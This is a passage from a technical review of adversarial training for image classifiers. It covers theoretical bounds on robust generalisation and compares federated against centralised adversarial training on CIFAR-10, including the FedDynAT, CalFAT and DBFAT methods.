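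The fairest baseline for the complete method is TRADES with AWP at 8/255, which takes about as long to train. Under GAMA, oracle-aligned training beats this baseline by 1.3 points at 8/255 and 3.1 at 16/255, and loses 0.2 points of natural accuracy. The gains held on a 34-layer Wide ResNet, at 1.9 and 3.5 points under AutoAttack. Training only at 8/255 therefore gives up about three points at 16/255 that could be gained with almost no loss of natural accuracy. Plain PGD training loses 33 points between 8/255 and 16/255. Recovering 11 of them requires training at a fixed budget of 16/255, which lowers natural accuracy by 16 points.

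## Mathematical analyses of the generalisation gap, for one learner and for many

Mathematical work on the gap between training and test robustness has tried to establish whether the gap is avoidable and how it depends on the amount of data, the perturbation budget and the length of training. Nearly all the proofs are for models far simpler than an 18-layer ResNet, so their relevance to CIFAR-10 depends on which of their assumptions matter.

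### How many examples robustness requires

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, started from a network that had fitted its attacked CIFAR-10 training images almost completely but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images, about 50 points lower. They wanted to know whether a shortage of data could cause such a gap, and studied an artificial problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each example x has d input values:

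$$x = y\,\theta^* + \text{noise}$$

The vector θ* is unknown to the learner, and its entries have a typical size of 1. Every input value contains Gaussian noise whose standard deviation σ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

With high probability, a learner can reach a natural error of at most 1% from a single example by multiplying it by its label and using the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Averaging n such products is enough for a robust error of 1% at a budget ε (up to 1/4) if n is at least a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. No learning algorithm can do much better, because with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples the robust error of any learned classifier is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

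Noise in the weights has little effect on accuracy for unaltered examples but helps an attacker a great deal. Each input value adds about 1 to the correct class's score on average, and an attacker who can change each value by up to ε can subtract ε times the average absolute weight. After training on n examples, the weights contain noise of size σ/√n, so the attacker removes about εσ/√n per value. The classifier withstands this only if n is larger than about ε²σ², which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

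With d = 3,072 (as in a CIFAR-10 image), σ = 4 and ε = 0.25, the classifier built from one example has a natural error well below 1%. Its average absolute weight is about 3.3, so an attack removes 0.82 of the 1 point per value, and the robust error is more than 25%. With 16 examples, the average absolute weight falls to about 1.2, the attack removes 0.29, and the robust error is practically zero.

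The proof that no algorithm can avoid this requirement uses a simple attack. From n examples, a learner can form only a rough estimate of θ*. If every value in that estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from examples of one class and add it to examples of the other. The two classes then look identical to the learner.

The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data, however. In a second artificial problem, every input value is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1 and needs only one example. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness. The layer made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

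Experiments with real images also showed that robustness needs more data. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, natural accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. This agrees with the large gains later obtained from generated CIFAR-10 images. According to the review of earlier theory in *Does Order Matter* (2026), guarantees on robust generalisation weaken as the dimension grows unless the problem has additional structure.

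These results explain why a large train-test gap is likely with 50,000 images, but not why robust test accuracy peaks and then falls, because the number of examples stays the same throughout training.

### Stability and the length of training

Analyses based on algorithmic stability take training time into account. They compare two networks trained by the same procedure, with the same starting weights and order of examples, on training sets that differ in one example. If the networks' losses on any image differ by at most s on average, the expected gap between test loss and training loss is also at most s. Training loss can therefore be misleadingly low only to the extent that the network depends on the particular examples it was trained on.

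Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, applied this idea to adversarial loss. Their main result assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. Let L_w be the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the weights, and L_wx the fastest rate at which its gradient can change with the input. In outline, the argument is as follows:

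1. The losses of the two networks differ by at most L_w times the distance between their weights, so it is enough to limit that distance.
2. In ordinary training, a step on the same example does not move the two networks further apart, provided that the learning rate α is small enough.
3. On average, one step in n uses the example that differs. Each network then moves by at most αL_w, so the distance grows by at most 2αL_w.
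4. Under attack, even a step on the same example can separate the networks. Their weights differ slightly, so the attacker may choose a different perturbation for each. The two attacked images can be up to 2ε apart, which can add 2αL_wx ε to the distance at every step.

Adding these contributions over T steps gives

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; 2L_w\Big(L_{wx}\,\varepsilon + \frac{L_w}{n}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

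With ε = 0, this is the known bound for ordinary training, which is small when n is large. The attack term grows with every step and does not contain n, so more data does not reduce it.

Longer training also brings the network closer to the lowest training loss. Xiao and colleagues add a standard estimate of the remaining training error, which is proportional to 1/(αT) at a fixed learning rate, to the bound on the gap. The total first falls and then rises as training continues. With illustrative values of 1 for L_w, L_wx and the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and n = 50,000, the total is lowest at αT ≈ 158 without attacks and at αT ≈ 2.2 with ε = 0.1, so the best time to stop comes about 70 times sooner. In the same analysis, averaging the weights over the whole run halves the bound on the gap.

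The bound's estimate of the distance between the two networks is close to the best possible, because for some convex losses that distance grows at least in proportion to ε√T, in addition to the term for the differing example. But a large distance between the weights does not guarantee a large gap between training and test loss. For a network of fixed size and a fixed number of steps, the gap must approach zero as the training set grows, because training and test averages then agree for all the weights the network could reach. The attack term in the bound stays the same, so with enough data the bound greatly overstates the gap.

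Xiao and colleagues also trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a fixed learning rate of 0.01, with budgets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10/255. Robust test accuracy declined faster at larger budgets. Wei and colleagues later observed a similar pattern with a falling learning rate. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the decline was roughly proportional to T at the smallest budget and closer to √T at large ones, and the theory does not explain this change.

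For non-convex losses, their bound assumes that the learning rate falls as 1/t and that the loss never exceeds a maximum B. The bound still grows in proportion to T. Since the gap cannot exceed B, the bound is uninformative once training is long enough for the bound to exceed B.

Uniform stability is defined by the worst possible training set, which makes the bounds pessimistic. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) averages over training sets instead, so its bounds depend on the data distribution. These bounds also grow with the training budget, and they reduce to those for ordinary training when the budget is zero.

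### When fitting noise is harmless

Benign overfitting occurs when a network fits its training data completely, including wrong labels, and still does well on new data. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that it can also occur under adversarial training. They studied a linear classifier on two-class data like those of Schmidt and colleagues, except that a small share of the labels was wrong. The trained classifier fits every label, but under moderate perturbations its natural and robust test errors come close to the share of wrong labels, which is the lowest achievable error.

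This happens because the number of input values d is much larger than the number of examples n. The classifier can then memorise each wrong label using a direction in the input space that has almost no effect on new examples. The theorem requires d to exceed a constant times n² log n. CIFAR-10 is far from meeting this condition, with 3,072 input values and 50,000 training images. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, which have many more weights than a linear classifier on the same images. It covers every ℓp norm with finite p, but not ℓ∞, the usual norm on CIFAR-10.

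When a model is trained without attacks, overfitting that does not harm its natural accuracy can still harm its robustness. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved this for linear regression with more weights than examples, even when the true relationship between inputs and outputs is robust. A penalty on large weights does not fully solve the problem, because under suitable conditions no penalty strength makes both the ordinary and the adversarial error small.

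*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* extends the positive result to a simplified transformer with one attention layer and a fixed output layer. Each input consists of M patches. One patch contains a signal vector μ that identifies the class, and the others contain only Gaussian noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the length of μ with the typical length of a noise patch. With N training examples, the outcome depends on N · SNR² and on the size of the budget ε relative to the signal:

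- If ε is below about ‖μ‖ divided by a logarithmic factor, the network learns to attend to the signal patch. Overfitting is harmless once N · SNR² exceeds a constant.
- If ε is larger than this but still below the order of ‖μ‖, the attack prevents attention from developing. The network weights all patches almost equally and behaves like a linear model. Overfitting can still be harmless, but this requires a higher N · SNR² and M times as much training.
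- If ε is at least ‖μ‖, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

In the first two cases, the robust test error satisfies

$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\,\big(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|}\big)^2\Big)$$

for some constant C. Suppose this bound is 0.03% at a budget of zero, which corresponds to an exponent of −8. At a budget of half the signal length the exponent shrinks to −2, and the bound rises to 13.5%. A moderate budget can therefore use up most of the margin long before it hides the signal completely.

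The experiments on artificial data used between 2 and 22 training examples with 16 patches each. The boundary between high and low test accuracy fell where N · SNR² was roughly constant, as the theorem predicts, so halving the SNR requires four times as many examples. This result is difficult to apply to photographs because real images have no known signal vector, and some show their class much more clearly than others.

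Differences of this kind can make overfitting harmful. Lee and Chung analysed a small network whose training set contains a few examples with no feature the network can learn robustly. The network learns the useful feature from the other examples but also memorises the noise in these few. Its robust training error goes to zero, while its robust test error stays at about 50% (the error rate of random guessing between two classes) or higher. This result is a mathematical counterpart of the hard-image explanation of robust overfitting. In the analysis of Lee and colleagues, hard examples also become more difficult to train on as the budget increases, which would make memorisation more important at large budgets.

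### Robust overfitting in very wide networks

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, followed robustness through the course of training. They relied on the neural tangent kernel, a tool for analysing networks whose layers are extremely wide. Each weight in such a network moves so little that the output changes almost linearly with the weights, and with squared loss there is an exact formula for the output at any time t. In the limit of infinite width, averaged over random starting weights, it is

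$$f_t(x) = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\Big(I - e^{-\Theta(X,X)\,\Xi(t)}\Big)\,y$$

Here X stands for the training images and y for their labels. The kernel Θ measures how much a training step on one image changes the output for another. In adversarial training, Ξ(t) replaces the time t used in ordinary training. It gives each training image its own effective training time, which advances faster when the attack on that image is stronger.

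The attack affects the result only through these clocks, and their effect eventually disappears. Suppose that two images do not influence each other, and that one clock runs at normal speed and the other at double speed. At time 1, the network still has 37% of its initial error on the first image and 14% on the second. By time 10, both errors are below 0.01% of their initial values, and the difference in speed no longer matters. In general, the exponential term goes to zero and the network converges to the one that ordinary training would have produced. Fu and Wang call this degeneration and consider it the main cause of robust overfitting. In their account, early stopping works because it ends training while the differences between the clocks still affect the network.

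If robustness comes from the clocks, a trainer should be able to set them directly. Fu and Wang did this on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 images to build an infinitely wide network and another 2,000 to adjust the clocks under attack. For a three-layer fully connected network, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 23.45%, compared with 2.81% for an infinitely wide network without this adjustment and 26.93% for a finite-width network with ordinary adversarial training. For a network with five convolutional layers, the corresponding figures were 23.48%, 1.65% and 11.12%. The formula can therefore describe moderately robust networks, but the experiment doesn't test whether degeneration causes the late decline in robust accuracy in networks of normal width.

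The size of that decline suggests that degeneration is at most part of the explanation. If training on CIFAR-10 had reached the limit described by the theory, the final network would have almost no robustness, but the Wide ResNet of Rice and colleagues still had 48.6% robust accuracy after 200 epochs. The curves level off well above the limit, although 200 epochs may be too few to reach it. The derivation also replaces the hard bound on perturbation size with an attack of adjustable speed, and the argument for degeneration requires small perturbations. The kernel in the formula is fixed from the start, whereas networks of normal width change their internal features during training.

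### Many learners with similar data

With several learners, some of the training data can influence each model indirectly. In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025) analysed a network of K agents with N examples each and no central server. In every round, each agent attacks one of its own examples, takes a gradient step, and then replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' parameters. If every agent is connected to every other and all the averaging weights are equal, this is the same as federated averaging with one local step per round.

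Cao, Rizk and colleagues (2023) had already studied how well such training converges, in *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs*. Hosseini and colleagues added a bound on the generalisation gap for convex losses:

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; 2L_w\Big(L_{wx}\,\varepsilon + \frac{L_w}{KN}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

This is the bound for one learner with KN in place of n. With L_w = L_wx = 1, ε = 0.1 and N = 10, the factor in front of the summed step sizes is:

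| Agents | Attack term | Sample term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.20 | 2 × 1/10 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
| K = 10 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.20 | 2 × 1/100 = 0.02 | 0.22 |

Ten agents reduce the sample term to a tenth, but the attack term stays at 0.20 for any number of agents. Averaging dilutes the influence of a changed example because only one agent holds it. But attacks can cause extra movement at every agent in every round, and the proof allows these movements to point in the same direction, in which case averaging does not reduce them.

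The gain in the table comes from the 90 additional examples. If the agents instead divide a fixed dataset, KN does not change. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images whether 10 or 100 agents share them, so the bound is the same as for centralised training. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect that splitting the data will cure or worsen robust overfitting.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the predictions with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier with a convex loss. They used 10 agents with 10 examples each. The examples had 200 input values and came from one of two Gaussian distributions, and a tenth of the labels were flipped. For this model and a budget in the ℓ2 norm, there is an exact formula for the worst perturbation, so a weak attack could not distort the results. They compared four network shapes over 15 trials:

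- In the complete network, every agent averages the weights of all ten equally.
- In the ring, each agent gives a weight of one third to itself and to each of its two neighbours.
- In the star-like network, agents give a weight of 0.95 to themselves and 0.05 to a neighbour.
- The isolated agents exchange nothing.

The robust generalisation gap grew with the perturbation budget and the number of steps for all four network shapes. It was smaller in the complete network than among isolated agents. The bound cannot explain this difference because it does not depend on the network's shape.

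The bound has the same 1/(KN) term for isolated agents, even though each learns from only N examples, because Hosseini and colleagues compare the test loss with the training loss averaged over all agents' examples. An isolated agent among ten has never trained on 90% of those examples, so its loss on them is effectively a test loss. This makes the gap small without improving the agent's model, so a smaller sample term does not prove that collaboration helps.

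### Clients with different data

Federated clients often hold different kinds of images. Sun, Niu and Wei (2023), in *Understanding Generalization of Federated Learning via Stability*, accounted for these differences in their generalisation bounds for federated training without attacks. They measured how far a client's data distribution is from the overall mixture by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. A client with equal numbers of images from only two of ten balanced classes has a distance of 0.8. Larger distances raise the bound, but the whole bound is divided by the total number of examples.

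Ding, An and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Smoothness Approximation Method Facilitate Generalization for Federated Adversarial Learning?*, extended this to adversarial training. Their heterogeneity lemma limits the difference between the gradient of client i's expected adversarial loss R_i and that of the average loss R:

$$\|\nabla R_i(\theta) - \nabla R(\theta)\| \;\le\; (2\varepsilon L_{wx} + 6L_w)\,D_i$$

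Here D_i is the largest of three total variation distances: between the client's attacked and unaltered data, between its unaltered data and the overall mixture, and between the attacked and unaltered versions of that mixture. The limit rises with ε, and Ding, An and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks make clients' data differ more.

The lemma does not establish this, because it gives only an upper bound. If all clients have the same distribution, their expected losses are identical and the left side is zero, yet D_i is still positive because attacked data differ from unaltered data. For photographs, D_i is probably close to 1 for every client at any budget, because total variation ignores how similar two images look and an attacked photograph is almost never identical to a natural one. D_i would then hardly distinguish an IID split from one in which each client has two classes.

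The adversarial loss is not smooth, which complicates stability analysis, so Ding, An and colleagues compare three ways to handle this. The surrogate approach uses the approximate smoothness from the single-learner analysis. The randomised approach averages each gradient over Q small random changes to the weights. The third approach assumes a shallow network with a large width s. The table lists the terms of each bound for plain averaging, without constants. There are m clients, the smallest holds n_min examples, D_max is the largest D_i, and Δ is the expected loss at the start minus its lowest possible value.

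| Approach | Approximation term | Convergence term | Heterogeneity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | $\varepsilon T\log T$ | $\dfrac{T\sqrt{\Delta\log T}}{m\,n_{\min}}$ | $\dfrac{T\log T\,(\varepsilon+1)D_{\max}}{m\,n_{\min}}$ |
| Randomised | $\dfrac{T^{1/4}\log T}{\sqrt{Q}}$ | $\dfrac{T^{3/4}\sqrt{\Delta}}{m\,n_{\min}}$ | $\dfrac{T\,((\varepsilon+1)D_{\max})^{1/3}}{m\,n_{\min}}$ |
| Wide network | none | $\dfrac{\sqrt{T\Delta}}{m\,n_{\min}}$ | $\dfrac{T(\varepsilon^2\sqrt{s}+1)D_{\max}}{m\,n_{\min}}$ |

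In the surrogate bound, as in that of Hosseini and colleagues, the term that comes directly from the attack does not shrink with more clients or more data. Differences between clients appear only in the last term, which does shrink, so with many examples the bound depends mainly on the budget and the length of training, and heterogeneity matters little. Ding, An and colleagues recommend the randomised approach, whose approximation term does not contain ε. But each bound in the table assumes different learning rates and omits different constants, so the bounds alone can't show which approach gives the smallest gap in practice.

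They also analyse slack aggregation, in which the server gives more weight to clients with a low adversarial loss. It divides the convergence and heterogeneity terms by a factor r and leaves the approximation term as it was:

$$r = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{2\hat m}{m}$$

Here α sets the strength of the reweighting, from 0 (plain averaging) towards 1, and $\hat m$ is the number of favoured clients. With α = 0.5 and a fifth of the clients favoured, r is 1.4, so the two terms shrink by 29%.

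This improvement may be smaller than it looks. Under these settings, each of the other clients has 1/1.4 of its usual weight in the average, which matches the factor r exactly. Each favoured client has 2.1 times its usual weight, so a single example there has more influence, which should reduce stability. The bound also applies to the reweighted loss, which gives less weight to clients with a high loss. As α approaches 1, the two terms go to zero, even though training then ignores most of the clients and should need more data.

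Ding, An and colleagues ran their main experiments on SVHN. The difference between training and test accuracy grew with the budget and was smallest with the randomised approach. It also shrank as the number of clients increased, but this result is hard to interpret because adding clients also made their data more alike. Each client took 100 − (m − 1)a per cent of its images from its own group of classes, where m is the number of clients and a is a fixed skew parameter. With a = 1, this share falls from 81% with 20 clients to 61% with 40. A smaller gap could also mean that the averaged network fitted the training images less well, with no gain in test accuracy.

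### Applying the bounds to deep networks on CIFAR-10

The stability bounds identify a plausible mechanism for robust overfitting. In adversarial training, the attacked images change with the weights, so small differences between two networks can compound in a way they cannot in ordinary training on a convex loss. This is a reason to expect more overfitting with larger budgets and longer training, and experiments at budgets up to about 10/255 show this pattern.

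The bounds fit the timing of robust overfitting much less well. They grow with the sum of the learning rates. In the usual 200-epoch schedule, the stages before, between and after the two learning-rate cuts contribute 10, 0.5 and 0.05 in units of rate times epochs, so the bound for convex losses reaches 95% of its final value before the first cut. The measured decline in robust accuracy begins just after that cut, and Wang, Li and colleagues saw no decline in a run without a cut. This does not contradict the theorem, because an upper bound allows a gap to open at any time, but something outside the theorem must determine when the gap opens.

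Two other observations differ from what the bounds suggest. The best-to-last drop shrinks when the budget rises beyond about 10/255, while the bounds keep growing. Generated images reduce the late decline, although the attack term does not depend on the amount of data.

Realistic numbers also cannot be put into the formulas. A network with ReLU activations has gradients that jump as the input changes, so strictly speaking it has no finite L_wx, and its loss is not convex in the weights. Even a calculable bound would limit the gap in loss rather than in accuracy, and the method with the smaller bound would not necessarily have the smaller gap. The stability bounds also do not cover the drop beyond the training budget, since they use the same ε for training and testing.

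The mechanism could be tested without any of these constants. A researcher could train two CIFAR-10 networks on training sets that differ in one image, using the same starting weights, image order and random numbers. Repeating this at budgets from 0 to 12/255 and measuring the distance between the networks' weights after each epoch would show whether attacks make them diverge faster. The run at a budget of 0 is a necessary baseline because deep networks can diverge from tiny differences even in ordinary training. If the distance grew no faster under attack than without it, the extra term in the bounds would have little to do with robust overfitting.

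## Federated and centralised training compared

To measure how much federated adversarial training reduces performance, researchers need three networks of the same design, trained on the same images against the same attack. One trains on all the images in one place, one on an even (IID) split across clients, and one on an uneven (non-IID) split, but few studies include all three. Comparing the first two shows the effect of distributing the training, and comparing the last two shows the effect of unequal data.

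### Even splits

*FAT* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) divided CIFAR-10 equally among 51 clients, giving each about 980 training images. All clients took part in every round, and half of each training batch consisted of attacked images. Under ten-step PGD at 8/255, robust accuracy was 38.58% with centralised training and 35.59% with federated training. Natural accuracy was 75.20% and 70.29% respectively. Both differences are larger than the sampling error of a test on 10,000 images, but *FAT* does not report how much the results varied across repeated runs.

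The loss of robust accuracy was 1.8 points on MNIST and 10.9 on Fashion-MNIST. Client drift can hardly explain the larger loss, because on these datasets the clients returned their weights after a single batch of 64 images. Part of the loss that seems to come from distributing the training may instead come from unfinished training. Each average over 51 clients uses 3,264 images, so one pass over the 60,000 training images produces about 18 shared updates, whereas a single learner with batches of 64 would make 938.

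With only five clients, federated training loses almost no accuracy compared with centralised training. Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, trained two convolutional networks, Network-in-Network and VGG-9, on CIFAR-10 with one local epoch per round. With an IID split, robust accuracy matched that of centralised training, at 42% and 44%, and natural accuracy was at most half a point lower.

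Another experiment by Shah and colleagues shows that averaging weights works well for adversarially trained networks. They trained two clients from the same starting weights on separate IID parts of CIFAR-10, then mixed the two sets of weights in different proportions. Mixtures had a much lower loss on the whole training set than either client's network alone, for both unaltered and attacked images.

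### Uneven splits

Shah and colleagues also gave each of the five clients 92% of the images of two classes and 2% of the images of every other class, so each client had 9,200 images from its two main classes and 800 from the other eight. Robust accuracy fell by six points with Network-in-Network and by eight with VGG-9.

Two other studies compare even and uneven splits of the data but don't include centralised adversarial training as a control. *CalFAT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used five clients and a small convolutional network, and divided each class among the clients using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1. In one split, a single client held all 5,000 deer images, and the clients held between 4,418 and 14,309 images each. *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a larger convolutional network and 100 clients,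 ten of which took part in each round.

The table gives natural accuracy followed by robust accuracy for plain PGD training on CIFAR-10. The test attack was PGD at about 8/255, with 10 steps in the first three rows and 20 in the others.

| Source | Clients | Centralised | Even split | Uneven split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and colleagues | 51 | 75.20% / 38.58% | 70.29% / 35.59% | – |
| Shah and colleagues, Network-in-Network | 5 | 75% / 42% | 74.5% / 42% | 67% / 36% |
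| Shah and colleagues, VGG-9 | 5 | 75% / 44% | 75% / 44% | 68.5% / 36% |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 | – | 75.89% / 42.16% | 46.96% / 26.74% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 | – | 58.75% / 26.11% | 15.27% / 13.00% |

Most of the measured loss comes from unequal data. An even split lowers robust accuracy by zero to three points, and an uneven one lowers it by a further 6 to 15. The last row of the table is the least certain, because in another comparison Zhang and colleagues report 46.84% natural accuracy for the same method on non-IID data, about 32 points more than in the table. The two experiments may have used different splits, but a gap this large makes the 13.11-point loss of robust accuracy a poor estimate of the usual effect of unequal data.

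An uneven data split also harms ordinary training. With Network-in-Network, it lowered natural accuracy by 8.5 points in ordinary training and 7.5 in adversarial training. Shah and colleagues describe the losses under adversarial training as much larger, but for natural accuracy this holds only for VGG-9, which lost 4 points in ordinary training and 6.5 in adversarial training.

It is less clear how the loss of robust accuracy depends on the number of clients. When Chen and colleagues raised the number from 5 to 20 and then 100 on skewed data, the robust accuracy of plain PGD training under 20-step PGD fell from 26.74% to 18.19% and then 15.37%. CIFAR-10 stayed the same size, so the clients' shares became smaller and probably more lopsided. Separating these effects would require repeating the series with even splits.

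The centralised controls are also weak by the standards of centralised research. Rice and colleagues reached 53.3% robust accuracy with early stopping on a PreActResNet-18, about ten points more than the centralised networks of Shah and colleagues, which used a constant learning rate. An even split might reduce robust accuracy more if both centralised and federated training used a better recipe. These losses in accuracy also don't show that the clients overfit. An averaged network may do badly on test images because it fits the training images badly too, and none of the comparisons in the table includes robust accuracy on training images.

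Zizzo and colleagues also tried a more realistic division of the data, with handwritten characters in 62 classes from 3,500 users. Three users trained in each round, with a perturbation budget of 0.3. Training failed to converge when half or all of each batch consisted of attacked images from the start. It converged when attacked images made up 10% of each batch for the first 200 rounds and 80% for the next 2,300, and the model reached 33.69% robust and 72.28% natural accuracy.

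Centralised training on the same data reached 37.21% and 82.11%, but it used a different optimiser, so the difference cannot be attributed to federation alone. Centralised training had the same trouble converging, which suggests that the users' different handwriting was not the main cause. All the models lost a further 10 to 20% under an attack with 100 steps and 40 random restarts, so the ordinary test had overstated robustness by more than the 3.5-point gap between centralised and federated training.

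### More local training between averages

Every round takes time and bandwidth, so it is attractive to train for many epochs on each client before averaging, especially in adversarial training, which needs more rounds. On the uneven five-client split, with one local epoch per round, Network-in-Network converged in about 300 rounds with ordinary training and about 800 with adversarial training.

More local epochs speed up the early rounds but let the clients' networks drift further apart. Shah and colleagues measured this drift with a score that compares two networks' internal signals, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (equivalent). In the later convolutional layers, clients scored lower after 50 local epochs than after 20. Scores were also generally lower with adversarial training than with ordinary training, probably because the clients' attacks diverge along with their networks.

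Their method, FedDynAT, limits drift in two ways. One is a falling number of local epochs:

$$E_t = E_0\,\gamma^{\lfloor t/F\rfloor}$$

Here $E_0$ is the initial number of local epochs per round, γ the decay factor and F the number of rounds between cuts. With $E_0$ = 50, γ = 0.5 and F = 5, clients train for 50 epochs in each of the first five rounds, 25 in each of the next five, and so on. Large local updates reduce the number of rounds needed early in training, when drift does little damage, and smaller updates limit drift later.

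The other is a penalty, taken from earlier work on ordinary federated training, for moving weights that matter to other clients. Client k minimises

$$L_k(\theta) + \lambda\sum_{j\neq k}(\theta-\theta_j)^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(I_j)\,(\theta-\theta_j)$$

where $L_k$ is its own adversarial loss, $\theta_j$ the weights that client j returned in the previous round, and $I_j$ an estimate of how much client j's predictions depend on each weight. If a weight differs by 0.1 from client j's value, it adds 0.5λ to the penalty when its importance is 50, but only 0.01λ when its importance is 1. The client can therefore adapt weights that others do not need.

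The table gives natural and robust accuracy for Network-in-Network on the uneven five-client split.

| Method | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 67.1% / 27.8% | 64.9% / 35.0% |
| Penalty only | 66.6% / 31.0% | 65.8% / 35.2% |
| Falling epochs only | 66.5% / 34.8% | 66.8% / 35.0% |
| FedDynAT (both) | 66.6% / 35.3% | 66.8% / 35.9% |

The schedule accounts for most of the gain at 50 rounds, and at 100 rounds FedDynAT leads plain averaging by less than a point. The lead at 50 rounds may also be exaggerated, because Shah and colleagues tried 1, 5 and 20 local epochs for the two methods without a schedule and reported the setting with the best natural accuracy. Another setting might have been more robust.

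FedDynAT reduces communication but does not recover the accuracy lost to unequal data. Plain averaging with one local epoch reached 36% robust accuracy after 800 rounds, about the same as FedDynAT after 100, while centralised training reached 42%. FedDynAT's communication saving is smaller than the eightfold reduction in rounds, because each client must send the importance of every weight as well as the weight itself, which doubles its upload.

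### Correcting for the local mix of classes

Suppose a client has nine photographs of cats for every photograph of a dog. When an image could be either, training with ordinary cross-entropy pushes the network to give "cat" nine times the probability of "dog". Its score for "cat" must then exceed its score for "dog" by ln 9, or about 2.2. A client with the opposite mix trains its network to favour "dog" by the same margin, and the server averages two networks that classify the same image differently.

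CalFAT, the method of Chen and colleagues, builds the local class frequencies into the loss so that the network does not have to learn them:

$$-\log\frac{\pi_y\,e^{f_y(x')}}{\sum_l \pi_l\,e^{f_l(x')}}$$

In this formula, x′ is the attacked image, $f_l$ is the network's score for class l, and $\pi_l$ is the share of class l in the client's data plus a small constant that prevents division by zero or logarithms of zero. In the example, π supplies the factor of nine, so the network can give "cat" and "dog" equal scores. The network of the client with the opposite mix can do the same, so the two networks' scores no longer have to differ. The training attack finds the perturbation that most changes the corrected prediction.

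Chen and colleagues prove that, under skewed labels, the variance between clients' weights tends to a positive constant with ordinary cross-entropy and to zero with the corrected loss. The proof assumes that images of a given class look alike at every client, that each client finds the best possible weights, and that each client's data grow without limit. It also assumes that each client has enough images of every class, because a client without images of deer cannot learn what deer look like. In the split described above, four of the five clients had no images of deer.

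An experiment with local training supports the proposed mechanism. Each client started from the same well-trained network and trained it for one epoch on its own data. The clients' networks fell to between 15% and 29% natural accuracy with GAIRAT, which gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, and had 0% accuracy on many classes. Natural accuracy was between 57% and 61% when the clients used CalFAT instead.

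The corrected loss greatly improves natural accuracy, but the gain in robustness is very small under stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10 with the small network, CalFAT raised natural accuracy from 46.96% with plain PGD training to 64.69%. Robust accuracy rose by 4.4 points under 20-step PGD but only from 22.47% to 22.91% under AutoAttack. Even this small gain is doubtful, because the paper reports two different AutoAttack accuracies for CalFAT at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05, 25.66% in one place and 20.35% in another, although the natural and PGD figures agree.

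Results look better with a ResNet-18, where CalFAT reached 47.85% accuracy under 20-step PGD on the skewed data, compared with 30.04% for plain PGD training. But Chen and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results for that network, so the gain could shrink in the same way.

### Weighting images by their distance from the boundary

DBFAT, the method of Zhang and colleagues, tries to get more out of each client's limited data by giving more weight to images close to the decision boundary. The client counts the PGD steps $d_i$ needed to make the network misclassify image i, and sets the image's weight in a batch of m images to

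$$\rho_i = 1 - \frac{d_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j}$$

In a batch of four images that need 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps, the weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. In a batch of 50 images that need between 1 and 10 steps, with an average of 5, the weights lie between 0.96 and 0.996. By this formula, the method hardly distinguishes between images in batches of the usual size.

DBFAT also penalises a client when its prediction for an attacked image differs from the shared network's prediction for the unaltered image. The shared network has learned indirectly from all the clients, so this penalty can limit the effect of one client's skewed data. It resembles the consistency penalties used in centralised training, with the server's averaged network as the teacher.

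On non-IID CIFAR-10, the complete method had 52.16% natural accuracy and averaged 27.80% under four attacks. Removing the weights lowered these figures to 48.44% and 25.89%, while removing the penalty lowered them to 51.04% and 26.84%. The weights seem to matter more than the penalty, which is surprising given how little they vary in large batches. The batches may have been very small, or the code may scale the weights differently.

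Zhang and colleagues also tested with AutoAttack. DBFAT's robust accuracy was 24.25% on IID data and 21.20% on non-IID data, modest improvements of 0.3 and 1.8 points over the best competing method. DBFAT still lost 3 points of robust accuracy and 20 of natural accuracy from IID to non-IID data. Without a centralised control, it is unclear how much accuracy had already been lost on IID data by dividing it among 100 clients.

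### Shared images and personal models

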